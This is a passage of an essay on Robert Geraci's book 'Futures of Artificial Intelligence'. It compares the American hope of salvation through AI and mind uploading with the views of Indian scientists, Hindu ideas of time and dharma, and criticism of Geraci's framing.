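# Robert Geraci's "Futures of Artificial Intelligence": Indian and American expectations of AI

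## The book and the idea of apocalyptic AI

*Futures of Artificial Intelligence: Perspectives from India and the U.S.* (2022) is a book by Robert M. Geraci, an American scholar of religion who studies what scientists and engineers believe. It is about hopes that developed around computing in the United States: that machines will soon have godlike intelligence, and that people will escape death by moving their minds into these machines. Geraci asks what Indian scientists and futurists make of those hopes.

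Oxford University Press published the book in New Delhi. Booksellers list it at 240 pages, while libraries count 12 pages of front matter and 213 after that. It has an introduction and five chapters. Going by the subtitles, "Waiting for the End of the World" deals with technology and history in India's fight for independence, and "The Iron Horsemen of the Apocalypse" with the way futurists mix religion and technology. "Bearers of the Apocalypse" turns to robots and India's digital future, and "Recoding Religion" to theological views of AI. The last chapter is "(Re)designing the Future".

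Catalogues date the book to either 2021 or 2022. A German library record of the online edition gives 2021 and notes a print edition from the same year, while the East Carolina University catalogue gives 2022. An entry for the online version of the introduction also gives 2022, so the difference is not simply between online and print. The book most likely came out a little late, and some cataloguers probably kept the planned year. When the organisation AI and Faith interviewed Geraci in 2021 for *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, the book was due that fall or winter. The e-book seller Numilog gives 12 January 2022 as the release date, and the bookseller Bookswagon gives 22 February for the hardback. Geraci's own list of publications at Knox College, where he now teaches, gives 2022.

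According to the publisher's summary, the American vision of AI has gained a foothold in India, but Indian scientists and futurists have revised it instead of adopting it whole. The publisher also claims that traditional Hindu values can add to the way the world thinks about AI, and that other visions should temper the American one. A reader could accept the historical claim and reject the advice, since interviews can show that Indian engineers change a belief but not that the change is an improvement.

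Geraci told AI and Faith that the book ends by exploring how people might begin to build global solutions into the design of AI. He acknowledged that promises of cosmic transformation might do some social good, but said Silicon Valley should not be the dominant source of all the values behind the technology.

### What Geraci means by "apocalyptic"

Geraci calls the American vision apocalyptic AI. He set out the idea in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), an article that compares popular science books about robots with the religious writings of ancient Jews and Christians. He finds three main elements in the ancient writings: believers feel alienated in the world as it is, long for a heavenly new world, and expect to live there in transformed, purified bodies.

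In a second article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci names the ancient texts behind the comparison. Some are Jewish works from outside the Hebrew Bible, such as 1 Enoch and 4 Ezra, and others come from the New Testament, including Revelation and Paul's letters. Their authors believe that God will very soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, and will then establish a kingdom free of it. They think human beings are tainted by sin and so need glorified, angelic bodies to live in that kingdom forever. They are certain all this will happen because God has planned it.

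The two main writers on the modern side are Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Kurzweil, an inventor, adopted many of Moravec's ideas and brought them to a far larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

The body alienates Moravec and Kurzweil because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades in which to think. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about a person's death. Geraci traces this view to a sharp division between mind and body, in which the mind has all the value and the body holds it back. He restated the theory with Simon Robinson in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019), where this division became a separate element, bringing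 the total from three to four.

Moravec expected the new world to arrive in two steps. First, robots would give humanity a life of ease, a "comfortable tribalism" that Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden. Then minds would leave the physical world for cyberspace, and machine intelligence would spread through the universe and turn its matter into one thinking computer. Moravec called this the "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil wrote of the universe waking up. Geraci and Robinson see an old Christian pattern in this sequence, in which Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem.

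Mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, takes the place of the purified body. Proponents reason that a person's identity consists in a pattern of brain activity, not in the flesh that carries it, and that science will eventually understand the brain well enough to copy that pattern into a machine. The copy would then be the same person, and since software can be copied repeatedly, that person need never die. Robot bodies would house such minds at first, and later a virtual body would be enough. Moravec and Kurzweil even expect to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. All of this depends on the premise about identity, because if a person is anything more than the pattern, an upload is only a close likeness of someone who has died.

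Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution to bring about the new age, whereas ancient believers relied on God. They think evolution now continues through technology, and their main evidence is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular short intervals. Kurzweil treats it as one case of a broader "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. This growth is supposed to lead to the Singularity, a predicted moment when technological progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes afterward. In the versions Geraci discusses, machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence at about that moment, and mind uploading becomes possible. Moravec and Kurzweil consider this outcome both inevitable and good.

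Writers grouped under the label disagree on some details. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci counts among the supporting authors, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Apocalyptic AI is also narrower than transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human limits, including death. A transhumanist may put all her hopes in biotechnology, but for proponents of apocalyptic AI, biotechnology might at best give people a few healthy decades until the machines are ready.

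### How far the comparison carries

The resemblance is close, and Geraci argues in the 2010 article that American beliefs about AI result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas around them. This causal claim is harder to establish than the resemblance, because people in many places have wanted to live for ever, and two groups with the same wish may come up with similar stories independently. Geraci concedes that no one could have predicted mind uploading from a study of ancient Christianity.

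Geraci has some direct evidence. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. In a 2026 podcast interview, Hunger for Wholeness' *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, Geraci pointed to the biblical allusions in Moravec's *Robot* and said he thought Moravec, who was not a Christian, used religious language on purpose. This shows that the two men knew the tradition and borrowed its vocabulary. American evidence can't settle whether they would have hoped for something else in a country without that tradition, which is a good reason to look at India. Hindu traditions have their own scheme of repeating world ages, the yuga cycle, and their own idea of right conduct and duty, dharma.

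Geraci's evidence from around 2010 shows that many Americans had encountered the idea of apocalyptic AI. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, which he promoted partly through the hobby site robots.net, 30 percent of respondents had read at least one apocalyptic AI book. A 2007 report by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress discussed the Singularity. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in the first graduate programme at Singularity University, a school that Kurzweil co-founded at a NASA research park in California.

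But people can read a book without believing it. When the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the Singularity in 2008, most of the contributors thought it far off or impossible. At Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's own university, many people told Geraci that they had never before discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. The vision has loud advocates and a wide audience in the United States, but it would be a mistake to contrast sceptical Indian engineers with a country full of believers.

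Geraci declines to say whether the promises will come true. In a 2010 article, he argued that the predictions deserve study because they shape public debate and funding "whether or not they are plausible". That is a sensible approach for a scholar of religion, who can describe a belief in resurrection without deciding whether the dead will rise. But he doesn't always sound neutral. The same article calls the apocalyptic strand of transhumanism an "authentic fake", a term from the historian of religions David Chidester for a fraudulent practice that still serves real religious purposes, such as giving people meaning and community. When asked for his own opinion, he told Hunger for Wholeness that he was "on the fence" about superintelligence and found it harder to believe in superabundance, the idea that machines will make everybody rich.

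### Hope, doom and worry

In the phrase "apocalyptic AI", "apocalyptic" refers to a hope of salvation, though most people take the word to mean the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson note that an apocalypse is properly a text about a divine revelation, and that the popular sense, with its nuclear wars and ecological collapse, is different. In 2008 Geraci wrote of the "fantastic paradise" that Moravec and Kurzweil imagine, a phrase that Thelot (2026) quotes in *The AI Apocalypse* to describe the techno-utopian dream. Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that the apocalyptic story was "profoundly hopeful".

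A doom narrative is a story in which advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. It may have the same godlike machines as apocalyptic AI, but it has the opposite ending. The same author can entertain both. Warwick's *March of the Machines*, for example, first appeared with the subtitle "Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World". Futurists can even use the fear of doom to argue for the hopeful view. Geraci's latest book, *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026), concerns futurists who claim that only extraordinary investment in technology can save humanity from extinction.

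People can worry about AI without believing either story, as Geraci does. He doesn't share Moravec's confidence, and in the 2026 interview his main concern was money and power rather than extinction by machines. Moravec had suggested that everyone would own shares in the robot companies and live off the proceeds. Geraci could not see why whoever invented such robots would give the shares away.

Geraci's thesis is about the hope of salvation through AI, so in the Indian case, evidence about that hope has to be kept separate from evidence about fears of AI. An Indian engineer who calls mind uploading nonsense has rejected the hope, but she may still fear that AI could kill everyone or take her job. If Indian films contain few murderous robots, that shows a lack of doom narratives, but their audiences may still be anxious about surveillance. A poll finding that Indians are relaxed about AI would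 not show whether they expect to live forever inside a computer.

### From Pittsburgh to Bangalore

Geraci was planning a dissertation on religion, science and art, and chose robotics as the science because he thought robots were cool. He then discovered that roboticists were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead. He later spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon and tried to meet Moravec, who replied that he was too busy making it happen to talk about it. For the book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life.

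By then Geraci was already looking for a contrast outside the West, and he found one in Japan. In the 2010 article he describes Shinto priests performing rituals when robots first entered factories, and cites the roboticist Masahiro Mori's remark that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. He concluded from this that a society could tell other religious stories about machines. He wrote that "we have no idea" about India.

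Geraci went to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 2012–13 on a Fulbright-Nehru grant to study the role of religion in Indian robotics and AI, and he began interviewing scientists and engineers there. He published *Temples of Modernity*, on religion and science in South India, in 2018. He returned to Bangalore in 2018–19 on a second grant, to research handcraft technologies. He told AI and Faith that he had first arrived with no particular agenda and "just wanted to see what people did". Living in India changed his research goals, and he became far more interested in how people build collective solutions to global problems.

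## What Indian scientists and engineers told Geraci

Between December 2012 and May 2013, Geraci interviewed nearly 100 scientists and engineers while he was a visiting scholar at the Indian Institute of Science. They came from universities, industry and Bangalore's hacker culture of independent tinkerers. He reported the results in *Temples of Modernity* and summarised them in an essay for the International Society for Science and Religion.

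His method was ethnography: he talked with people at length and watched them at work. Renny Thomas and Geraci (2018) defend this approach in *Religious Rites and Scientific Communities*, arguing that a survey forces people to answer in the surveyor's terms. That matters in Bangalore, where scientists disagree about whether a ceremony led by a priest counts as religion. The drawback is a lack of numbers. In his essay, Geraci reports what "most" scientists thought, which could mean 55 of them or 95, and he doesn't say how many worked on AI or robotics.

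### Mind uploading

Most of the scientists rejected mind uploading and the other promises of technological salvation that Geraci had studied in the United States. But young Indians were inquiring into such claims, and he concluded in the essay for the International Society for Science and Religion that India was poised to contribute substantially to transhumanism. These young people did not necessarily believe the claims, and some may have dismissed them as nonsense.

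The essay doesn't explain why the others said no, although their reasons matter. An engineer who thinks uploading is too difficult might change her mind if neuroscience improved, but one who thinks a person is more than a pattern in the brain would not. Another might have no opinion on the philosophy and regard the subject as a waste of an engineer's time. Only some of these reasons would have anything to do with India.

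The publisher's summary of the later book says that Indian scientists and futurists revise the American vision, which is different from rejecting it. The clearest example comes from the futurists. In *Transhumanism in India*, Ahamad, Madan and Singh write as members of the India Future Society and argue that Indian heritage is naturally compatible with transhumanism. They cite the ancient pursuit of long life and the avatars of Hindu gods, whose changes of form they compare to morphological freedom, the transhumanist idea that people should be free to alter their bodies. They keep the transhumanist goals and give them an Indian ancestry, which fits Geraci's account well. But they are advocates, so their enthusiasm doesn't show what an ordinary engineer in Bangalore thinks.

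The Oxford Institute of Population Ageing's *Envisioning horizons of immortality* describes a movement for radical life extension in high-tech centres such as Silicon Valley and Bangalore. The movement's supporters hope biotechnology will let them live much longer without leaving their bodies, so they are evidence of transhumanism in Bangalore but not of apocalyptic AI.

Transhumanism was only part of what Geraci wrote about. Only one of the six chapter titles in *Temples of Modernity*, "India's transhumanist landscapes", mentions it. Most of the others refer to nationalism or to religion, including Hindu icons and rituals in scientific spaces. The summary in New Books Network's *Robert M. Geraci, "Temples of Modernity"* says only that transhumanist ideas "now percolate" within Indian visions of science and technology.

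### Religion at work

Dozens of the people Geraci approached told him that religion and science had nothing to do with each other in India, but that they would be happy to talk. He soon came to doubt that the two were unrelated. He told AI and Faith that scientists spoke of religion and science as separate "siloes" but did not keep them apart in practice. He admitted that a scholar of religion may be inclined to see religion wherever he goes. The festival of Ayudha Puja is a useful check on this tendency because anyone can observe it.

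People usually translate the name as "worship of the machines". The festival falls in September or October and is especially popular in Karnataka, the state that includes Bangalore, where it is a government holiday. Warriors once cleaned and honoured their weapons at the festival, and farmers and others later brought their own tools. Geraci arrived in December 2012, after that year's festival, so he only heard about it during his main fieldwork. Thomas had taken part that year while doing his own research at the institute. In 2016 the two men attended several departments' celebrations.

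Thomas and Geraci describe how technical and office staff clean the workshops, hang garlands on the equipment and mark it with sandalwood paste or vermilion. They set up pictures of gods such as Ganesha and Saraswati. A priest, or a member of staff acting as one, chants in Sanskrit for ten or fifteen minutes and offers food to the gods, which the participants then eat or take home. Afterwards the workshops generally stay shut for two days, because many people, especially the mechanics, consider it inauspicious to touch the tools. The Materials Science Department worried that a ceremony might disturb the sensitive machinery in its workshop, so it now holds the ceremony in a hallway.

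One professor guessed that 80 percent of the institute's community took part. Thomas and Geraci also found that the great majority of scientists and engineers joined in, for various reasons. A self-described atheist went to show support and eat the food. One well-known chemist preferred not to have the ceremony in his laboratory, though his students attended the one in the department's workshop.

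Other observers have seen similar practices. The anthropologist Robert Anderson, whom Thomas and Geraci quote, watched the festival at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai in 1967, when flowers and symbols decorated the new computer. Counterpoint's *Religious Rituals and Scientific Laboratories* adds that scientists from the Indian space agency visit a prominent Hindu temple to pray for their missions. Thomas's own book, reviewed in Physics Today's *Searching for religion in the laboratory*, is about religion at an elite research institute in Bangalore. His work supports Geraci's, but as Geraci's co-author he is not fully independent.

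Most of the scientists called Ayudha Puja Hindu and religious, but a substantial minority insisted it was "cultural". Thomas and Geraci think these scientists associate religion with the home and the temple, so they need another word for a ceremony at work. They object to the word because of its political effect. Many of the institute's scientists come from Brahmin castes, the traditional priestly group, and calling their ritual "culture" makes one form of Hinduism the normal way of life for everybody there. The institute does not give Christmas or Eid comparable recognition. Few non-Hindus seemed to resent the festival, but Thomas and Geraci ask whether including non-Hindus also silences some of them.

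All this is good evidence that religion and science mix in Indian laboratories. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because people in the workshops prayed to the gods and not to the machines, despite the festival's English name. They mostly ignored the equipment, apart from leaning on it or putting food on it. A physicist's enjoyment of the festival doesn't show that he or she expects a computer to become godlike or save anyone from death.

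Geraci connects the festival with mind uploading through the broader idea of technological enchantment, by which he means that technology can give people meaning, community and a sense of transcendence, as traditional religion does. AI and Faith's *A Day to Honor Our Machines*, an appreciative essay on the book by Dan Forbush, shows how broadly a reader can apply the idea. Forbush says he first felt such enchantment when he got a Slinky at about seven. If one term covers a toy spring, a garlanded lathe and eternal life in a computer, it doesn't help us much to distinguish them, and those differences are what matter in Geraci's comparison of India and America.

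### Science for the nation

Indian nationalists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries also hoped for salvation through science, but for their country. According to Geraci's essay for the International Society for Science and Religion, opponents of British rule dreamed of science as religious work for the nation, and this dream was crucial to early nation-building. He found that it still influenced how the scientists and engineers he met talked, and often what they did.

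The scientist J. C. Bose is an early example. He moved from physics to studying plants and combined his research with Vedantic monism, a Hindu philosophy in which all reality is one. Thomas and Geraci cite the scholar Ashis Nandy, who argued that Bose helped Indians keep their self-esteem when a foreign power seemed superior in everything.

Some nationalists went further and argued that ancient texts proved Indians had already discovered advanced technology. Geraci encountered this belief in his fieldwork, before Prime Minister Narendra Modi promoted it publicly in 2014. Meera Nanda, a critic whom Thomas and Geraci discuss, says that Hindu nationalists use such claims to strengthen their own position and attack secular society. An engineer can want her work to serve the country without believing these claims, but the two ideas share a history, and anyone who recommends the first as a corrective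 to Silicon Valley should know about the second.

National service contrasts with apocalyptic AI, in which Moravec and Kurzweil promise that individuals will escape death. A scientist who works for the nation hopes to improve people's lives within a normal lifespan, and she might well find mind uploading irrelevant.

Geraci's essay doesn't support the claim that his interviewees rejected immortality because India had more urgent problems. He writes that he learned a good deal about funding priorities, international travel and the education system, but he doesn't say what the priorities were. He doesn't mention poverty, or report that anyone weighed the needs of the public against the cost of futuristic research. An Indian engineer could reasonably make this argument, but it would be wrong to attribute it to these engineers on so little evidence.

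### What the later book adds

On his faculty page at Manhattan College, where he used to teach, Geraci describes his two books on India. The first investigates how religion appears in Indian science. The second, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, explores stories about AI and how they travel around the world.

The second book doesn't seem to be based on a second study of the same kind. Geraci returned to Bangalore from December 2018 to May 2019, this time to the National Institute of Advanced Studies, but his grant was to study how Indians with ties to more than one country express their heritage by making, selling and discussing handwoven sarees. He wrote a book on that subject with his wife. He may well have talked to engineers about AI then, but he links the nearly 100 interviews to *Temples of Modernity*, and the publisher's summary of the later book doesn't mention them.

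Geraci had also compared the two countries before his second stay, in *A Tale of Two Futures* (2016), an article about technology and the end of the world in American and Indian thought. At least part of the later book's central idea therefore goes back to his first visit.

### Comparing the two countries

In Bangalore, Geraci mainly interviewed people with ordinary scientific and technical jobs. His American evidence came first from popular science books, on which he built the theory of apocalyptic AI, and then from a summer at Carnegie Mellon in 2007 and several years in Second Life, where some transhumanists were building digital utopias. Someone who writes a bestseller about living forever is unusual in any country, and people who spend their evenings in a virtual world are probably more open than most to the idea of moving into one. If the Bangalore interviewees reject mind uploading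 and Kurzweil looks forward to it, this may be because Kurzweil is a futurist, not because he is American.

The roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, few of whom are devotees of Moravec, are a closer match for the Bangalore scientists. In a 2020 article, Geraci acknowledges that many scientists in robotics and AI take little or no notice of apocalyptic promises. So it may well be that working scientists in the two countries have similar opinions about uploading and that the main contrast is between their futurists. To find out, someone would have to ask engineers in Pittsburgh and Bangalore the same questions, and separately compare Kurzweil's books with the writings of groups like the India Future Society.

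*A Tale of Two Futures* draws on interviews and observations from both countries. From these, its abstract makes the strong claim that technological progress has become the critical part of cultural expectations about the end of this world and the arrival of a new one. This is hard to reconcile with the views of a group of Indian scientists who mostly rejected technological salvation, unless Indians hope for something other than uploading, such as the return of a golden age in the Hindu cycle of time.

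The evidence is also mismatched, because the American material is mostly about what authors believe, while much of the Indian material is about what scientists do. Geraci has a good reason for looking at practice, since he thinks that scholars put too much weight on belief and that many religious traditions don't treat it as central. But a fair comparison would then need to include the practices of American engineers, such as what they do in their laboratories at Christmas.

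The setting may also have affected the answers. Thomas and Geraci conducted their interviews in English, and Geraci was a visiting American professor who had said he was interested in religion. Some scientists compared India with the United States in their answers, telling him that India was not like his country.

Geraci warns against reading too much into the interviews, writing for the International Society for Science and Religion that his observations "cannot be easily or simply extrapolated" to all Indians or all Hindus. He also denied having found something unique to Indians, and called the mixtures of religion and science he saw "local versions of global trends". In 2026, he told Hunger for Wholeness that the problem was not really one of the West against everyone else. He feared that someone who grew up with strong communal values might drop them for a $400,000 job at a technology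 company, the kind of job Bangalore's engineers might be offered.

The interviews are also old by the standards of AI. Geraci finished them in 2013, more than nine years before ChatGPT introduced the public to large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Opinions about mind uploading may not have changed much, because language models don't copy brains. But scientists who dismissed talk of godlike machines in 2013 were judging far weaker technology and might answer differently now.

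## Hindu ideas of time and duty in Geraci's argument

The Bangalore scientists who dismissed mind uploading may still have expected technology to transform the world. In *A Tale of Two Futures*, Geraci argues that Indians have their own story about how the present age will end. He begins with how each religion structures time.

### Two ways for the world to end

In the Christian view, history moves in a line towards a final conflict, followed by the New Jerusalem. For centuries, theologians fitted technological progress into this view. American technology enthusiasts have kept the linear view of history without the Christianity, and expect a Singularity and then an eternal world of machine intelligence.

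In Hindu thought, history is cyclical. The world declines through four ages, from the glorious satya yuga to the miserable kali yuga, in which people now live, and then the satya yuga returns. Geraci writes that we should expect science and technology to be crucial to that return, judging by popular Indian ideas about them.

| | Christian tradition | American technologists | Hindu tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
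| Shape of time | A line | A line, with accelerating progress | A repeating cycle |
| What ends | The present sinful world | The world of biological life | The kali yuga |
| What follows | The New Jerusalem, forever | A world of machine intelligence, forever | The satya yuga, until the next decline |
| Role of technology | Theologians give it a place in God's plan | It creates the new world | It helps the first age return |
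| Who is saved | The faithful, in purified bodies | People who upload their minds, and perhaps the simulated dead | Unclear from Geraci's abstract |

In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) explains that most Jews stopped expecting an imminent end of the world almost two thousand years ago, but Christians kept the expectation, and it remained especially strong among American Protestants. He thinks this Christian idea of history pervades American culture so thoroughly that even atheists absorb it.

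He also borrows a theory from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, who held that people treat gods as trading partners for things no human can supply, such as immortality. People who stop trusting the gods may look for another supplier, and in the twentieth century science looked like a promising one. Geraci admits that the theory may be "wildly inaccurate" about the origin of religion, but he thinks it describes these people perfectly.

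The theory suggests another explanation for the Indian interviews. If people turn to machines for immortality after losing faith in religion, then scientists who are still devout Hindus have less reason to do so, regardless of how Hinduism conceives of time. If so, Indian atheists should find uploading more attractive than their devout colleagues do. Geraci's report that "most" scientists rejected uploading is not detailed enough to test this.

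On Geraci's account, India already had an end-of-the-world story when Kurzweil's arrived, and it too leads to a better world. An Indian who is indifferent to the Singularity isn't necessarily less hopeful than an American who longs for it. But the Hindu golden age, the satya yuga, has happened before, so believers know roughly what to expect, whereas nobody can predict what will follow the Singularity. Every satya yuga also decays, so a permanent machine paradise has no obvious place in the Hindu scheme.

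The two stories differ most over who benefits. Moravec and Kurzweil promise that a particular person will survive with her memories intact, while the return of the satya yuga renews the world for whoever is alive at the time. The *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Hindu legal text, credits people of the first age with four hundred years of life free from disease. That might appeal to a supporter of life extension, but those people still died. Many Hindus also expect to be reborn and hope eventually to escape rebirth. To them, an endless life inside a computer could seem to prolong what they hope to escape.

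Timing is another difficulty. The ancient apocalyptic writers in Geraci's theory thought the end was near, but by the traditional Hindu count, the kali yuga began in 3102 BCE and lasts 432,000 years, so nearly 427,000 years remain. Some modern teachers use much shorter counts, and people can feel that an age is ending whatever the count. Still, an engineer who takes the traditional figure literally has no reason to expect AI or anything else to bring the new age in her lifetime.

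The Hindu story eases the conflict between the article and the interviews, because a scientist could reject uploading and still believe that science will help bring back a golden age. The nationalist hope of restoring India's greatness through science could be a secular version of that belief.

Geraci claims that technology is now critical to expectations about the end of the world. For this to be true in India, some people there would have to connect technology with the end of the kali yuga. An engineer who wants science to serve her country may never have thought about that connection.

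The clearest example comes from Nepal, where the anthropologist Holly Walters found that some Hindus expect AI to renew the world. They believe that Kalki, the last incarnation of the god Vishnu, will arrive as an artificial being, so in their view a machine does help to end the age. Geraci and Stephen Kaplan, who has written on Hindu theories of consciousness, cite Walters in a chapter of a collection that Mayuri Patankar reviews in AI and Faith's *The Ethics of Everything*. However, the beliefs of some Nepali Hindus are poor evidence of what Indian scientists expect.

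### Ritual and consciousness

The Nepali belief begins with a priestly tradition, described by Geraci and Kaplan, that people in the kali yuga make mistakes when they perform ceremonies. Robots might perform them without mistakes.

Religion Watch's *With rise of AI, concerns about ritual automation grow in Hinduism, Buddhism* (2023) summarises an article by Walters on robotic arms that move candles in front of the gods in temples across India. Kerala also has an animatronic temple elephant. Unlike the tools that people honour with a ritual at Ayudha Puja, these machines perform rituals themselves. Walters describes a debate among religious professionals about whether such robots will replace worshippers.

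Geraci and Kaplan (2024), in *Hinduism and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss what AI could mean for puja, the worship of gods, often with offerings of food or light, and for darshan, in which the worshipper and the god look at each other. If the value of puja lies in doing it correctly, a reliable robot might improve on a tired priest. A robot seems less able to take the worshipper's place in darshan, because a robotic arm holding a lamp doesn't see the god.

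The chapter also covers Hindu philosophers' theories of body, mind and consciousness. These bear directly on mind uploading, which depends on the premise that a person is a pattern of brain activity. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) summarizes the Hindu alternative, in which each individual has an atman, an essence that persists from one life to the next, while matter, energy and space make up prakriti, the other part of the universe.

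A pattern of brain activity seems to belong to prakriti. An engineer might therefore copy it perfectly and still have no reason to think the atman had moved into the machine. Geraci's interviewees could have objected to uploading on these grounds, but he doesn't report that they did.

The same ideas may allow for conscious machines. Patankar writes that devotees often attribute consciousness to things that aren't human, and if an atman can pass from one body to another, a philosopher could ask whether a machine might be a suitable body. Buddhists, who generally deny a permanent self, have considered a similar possibility. In his 2024 article, Geraci mentions that the Dalai Lama once thought it at least possible that a consciousness could be reborn in a computer.

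Geraci proposes that we could recognise a machine as the equal of a human being if it asked to join a religious community. Today's ritual robots fail this test because they chant mantras or wave burning camphor only as engineers programmed them to, not by choice. But a chatbot that has learned from human writing might ask to join a temple just because people write such things, so the request alone would not show that the machine cared about the answer.

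### Dharma as a guide to design

Dharma means right conduct and duty, and also the order they uphold. Hindu tradition ties it to the yuga cycle. One old image shows dharma as a bull that loses a leg with each age, until it stands on only one in the kali yuga. A return to the satya yuga therefore requires people to behave well again. A computer far more intelligent than any human might do nothing to bring this about.

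Hindus have argued for centuries about what dharma requires. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, is especially interested in viśeṣa-dharma, which concerns right and wrong in a particular context, such as how a soldier's duty differs from a doctor's. Traditional texts also assign duties by caste, which few AI designers would want to copy, so anyone who brings dharma into engineering must decide which parts to leave out.

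Varshney applies the idea to alignment, which he describes as teaching a language model to behave in line with desired values. He argues that a company repeats a colonial habit if it treats its own Western ethics as universally correct and builds them into a closed model. He prefers open models that communities can adapt to their own values, drawing on knowledge that Western philosophy has excluded. His example is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health developed by training Meta's Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens, or pieces of text, in Kiswahili and teaching it to answer questions about health care and farming in East Africa.

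Varshney also describes low-rank adaptation, a way to train a small set of adjustments that developers add to a model when they run it. The training takes little computing power. In principle, a clinic and a court could use the same model with different adjustments, which gives context-specific duty a clear technical meaning. The danger is that a model trained to follow each community's standards may follow cruel ones, and the people who suffer under them may have had no say in choosing them.

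### The values Geraci would add

Varshney's design shows how a Hindu concept might change an AI system, but Geraci didn't propose it. In its summary of *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, Geraci's publisher promises "traditional Hindu values" and technologies that advance human flourishing, but doesn't say which values. Geraci told AI and Faith in 2021 that people should look for cultural resources around the world and use them in technology and government policy, again without naming a Hindu value. On this evidence, the book's proposal is general.

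Geraci is more specific in *Global Values and Virtuous AI*, an essay he wrote after the book. He starts from the idea that how people talk about a technology affects what they do with it, and he thinks most talk about AI comes from the apocalyptic vision. Borrowing a term from the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, he wants to "provincialize" Silicon Valley by treating its vision as one local view among many, though he doesn't claim that all views lead to equally good results.

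The essay takes two Indian values from the struggle for independence. One is swaraj, or self-rule, which can apply to an individual, a community or a nation, though Gandhi considered individual self-rule more important than national self-rule. Geraci would apply it by building AI that protects its users, for instance by identifying fake news or by finding and dealing with sexual images shared without consent. This would change what engineers build, because a system designed to serve its users differs from one designed to serve advertisers. But a privacy campaigner could ask for the same protections without knowing anything about Gandhi's ideas.

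Swadeshi means self-sufficiency. British rule had deskilled Indian workers and destroyed the country's exports, and in the first half of the twentieth century Indians debated whether to buy foreign goods, which were always cheaper and often better. Geraci suggests that a goal of universal swadeshi could guide decisions about AI and the economy, so that machines don't put everyone out of work. He doesn't say which jobs a government should protect or who would pay for it. An official could also invoke swadeshi to defend a domestic AI company that offers bad products and fires its staff.

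Neither value is specifically Hindu, since Indians of other religions also fought for self-rule. We can't tell from them which "traditional Hindu values" the publisher had in mind. Other writers have made more direct connections. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *A Hindu perspective on AI risks and opportunities* links aparigraha, or non-possessiveness, to privacy.

Geraci's other two examples come from Korea, where he has worked with the scholar Yong Sup Song. The first, jeong, is a deep bond that people form through good and bad experiences together, and it obliges them to give as well as take. Geraci thinks it could help set limits on surveillance, because companies and governments now collect people's data and give little back. The second, Hwarangdo, was an ancient military organisation for young people, whose members sang, danced and promised never to kill without just cause.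 Geraci uses it to argue that military robots must value life. The aim is sound, but armies already have rules about whom soldiers may kill, and the hard part is getting a machine to apply them on a battlefield.

Geraci's ideas about policy are more conventional. In AI and Faith's *Exploring Technology, Faith, and the Future*, he calls for governments to subsidise tools that serve the public and penalise harmful ones. He fears that rules written only in Silicon Valley would favour efficiency, profit and mind uploading. He finds a better starting point in the Hebrew Bible's concern for widows and orphans, so he doesn't look only to Asia for values.

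Finding good values may be easier than getting people to act on them. Geraci worries that robots "will share our values all too well" and pursue power and profit as people do. In his 2026 conversation with Hunger for Wholeness, he recalled that the historian Lynn White had blamed Christianity for the environmental crisis. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan replied that people in China had cut down their forests too, including Buddhist monks who were supposedly vegetarian but cleared land to raise cattle. If Buddhist values didn't save the forests, there is little reason to think Hindu values will restrain a technology company merely because its engineers admire them.

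In the second part of that conversation, Hunger for Wholeness' *Future-Proofing Humanity and Building a Global Mind with Robert Geraci*, Geraci suggested starting with what people want in their daily lives, such as food, shelter and meaningful work, because he thinks they agree about these far more than about religion. This is a more practical basis for a worldwide policy, but it gives Hindu ideas a smaller role, since Indians and Americans can ask AI companies to help provide housing and decent jobs without first agreeing about dharma.

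## Objections, reception and evidence from other sources

In June 2022 the Indian news agency IANS sent out a notice of *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*. Lokmat Times posted it online automatically from the agency's feed, under the title *Rethinking India's global approach to AI* (2022). The notice repeats the publisher's description and lists the chapters, but does not assess the argument. Geraci cites the book in his 2024 article on religious robots as evidence that the American vision has reached other countries.

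The most searching criticism of Geraci's work on AI came out three years before the book, so it doesn't address the book itself. But it raises a problem for any comparison of India and America.

### Race, Islam and the Western "we"

Syed Mustafa Ali, who writes about race and computing, presented his critique in April 2018 at a conference in Bedford, England, where Geraci gave a keynote lecture. Ali argues that race and religion took shape together when European Christians conquered and classified other peoples, so nobody can properly explain one without the other. Geraci lists ethnicity among the things connected with robotics and then sets it aside. Ali found only two references to race in the works he consulted.

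Geraci also writes that apocalyptic AI reflects "our" traditional religious concerns, and Ali asks whose concerns they are. They belonged to Western Christians and their secular heirs, and the people who promote apocalyptic AI are mostly white Western men. Careless use of "our" presents their history as everyone's.

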